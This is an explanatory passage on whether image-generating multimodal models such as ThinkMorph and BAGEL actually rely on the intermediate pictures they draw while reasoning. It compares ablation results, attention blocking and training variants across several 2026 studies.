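The fall from 0.638 to 0.099 might mean that the tasks are almost impossible without intermediate pictures. Xu and colleagues also trained separate versions of the model without the full chain. One learned from the full text but only one picture per problem. Another learned from all the pictures, with meaningless placeholders instead of text.

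| What is missing | Removed from the trained model | Missing from training as well |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful intermediate text | 0.533 | 0.629 |
| Intermediate pictures | 0.099 | 0.527 |

Removing the intermediate pictures lowered the original model's score by 84%, but a version trained with a single picture scored only 17% less than the original. The 84% drop measures how much one trained model relies on the pictures, while the 17% gap is closer to how much the tasks require them. A model that always had the previous board during training gets no practice drawing the next one without it. Likewise, removing the text lowered the original model's score by 0.105, but a model trained without meaningful text did almost as well as the original.

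Even the 0.527 may understate what a model can do with one picture. Some tasks require the intermediate pictures as part of the answer, so a model that draws only one may lose marks even if it has solved the problem. The comparison also doesn't show that the tasks can be done without drawing, since the answer is itself a picture.

On VStar, the effect of removing the pictures can depend heavily on the model. Pictures hurt ThinkMorph's performance, but Bagel-Zebra-CoT scored 52.9% with its pictures and 40.3% without them. Both models are built on BAGEL and differ in their later training. Removing the pictures also caused a noticeable loss for a third model, Pixel-Reasoner, according to an ablation by Yang, Zhu and Huang that *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) reproduces. In most of the other cases in that ablation, removal made little difference. The task doesn't seem to require a drawing, because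 ThinkMorph did best of all, at 71.7%, when it answered immediately with no reasoning in text or pictures.

Training can also be designed to make a model rely on the pictures it draws. In *How and What to Imagine?*, Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL to draw a panorama of a room shown from two viewpoints, then answer questions about the room. To test reliance, they let the model draw the panorama but blocked attention to it during answering. After standard training, this barely changed accuracy. They then trained another version with half of one view hidden during answering but not during drawing, so that the panorama was the only source for the missing part. Blocking attention to the panorama in this version lowered accuracy substantially on most of the benchmarks tested.

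During the test, both views were fully visible again, so the second model had as much information as the first, but it had learned in training to get some of that information from the panorama. In terms of the causal graph, Yang and colleagues had weakened the direct arrow from input to output during training, and the model kept using the route through the panorama afterwards. Yet a version that never drew anything scored 80.6% on questions like those in training, compared with 84.0% for the version that relied on its panorama, so the pictures helped somewhat but most questions did not require them.

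Training can also remove a model's reliance on the pictures it draws. Chen and Huang used ThinkMorph's own drawings to train it to answer without drawing. One version, trained only on navigation problems, scored 92.9% on 1,092 visual-search questions whether or not it received a helpful picture. Another version, also trained on visual search, scored about 99% either way, and 96.5% when it saw only the helpful picture, without the original image. For that version, the picture was not necessary but was sufficient, probably because it reproduced most of the original image.

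A picture may also make no difference because it is badly drawn. Yang and colleagues found that panoramas drawn by BAGEL left the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, at 56.7%, while correct panoramas raised it to 67.5%. Removing BAGEL's panoramas would therefore have wrongly suggested that panoramas could not help Qwen3-VL-235B.

Overall scores cannot show whether a model's pictures are wrong or the model misreads them. *MentisOculi* (2026) found that no visual aid reliably beat reasoning in text on its puzzles, and either problem could explain that result. *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) separates the two on 500 spatial questions by replacing the model's drawing with a verified correct one, presented as the model's own. The paper concludes that a model has to learn both to produce good pictures and to use them in its later reasoning.
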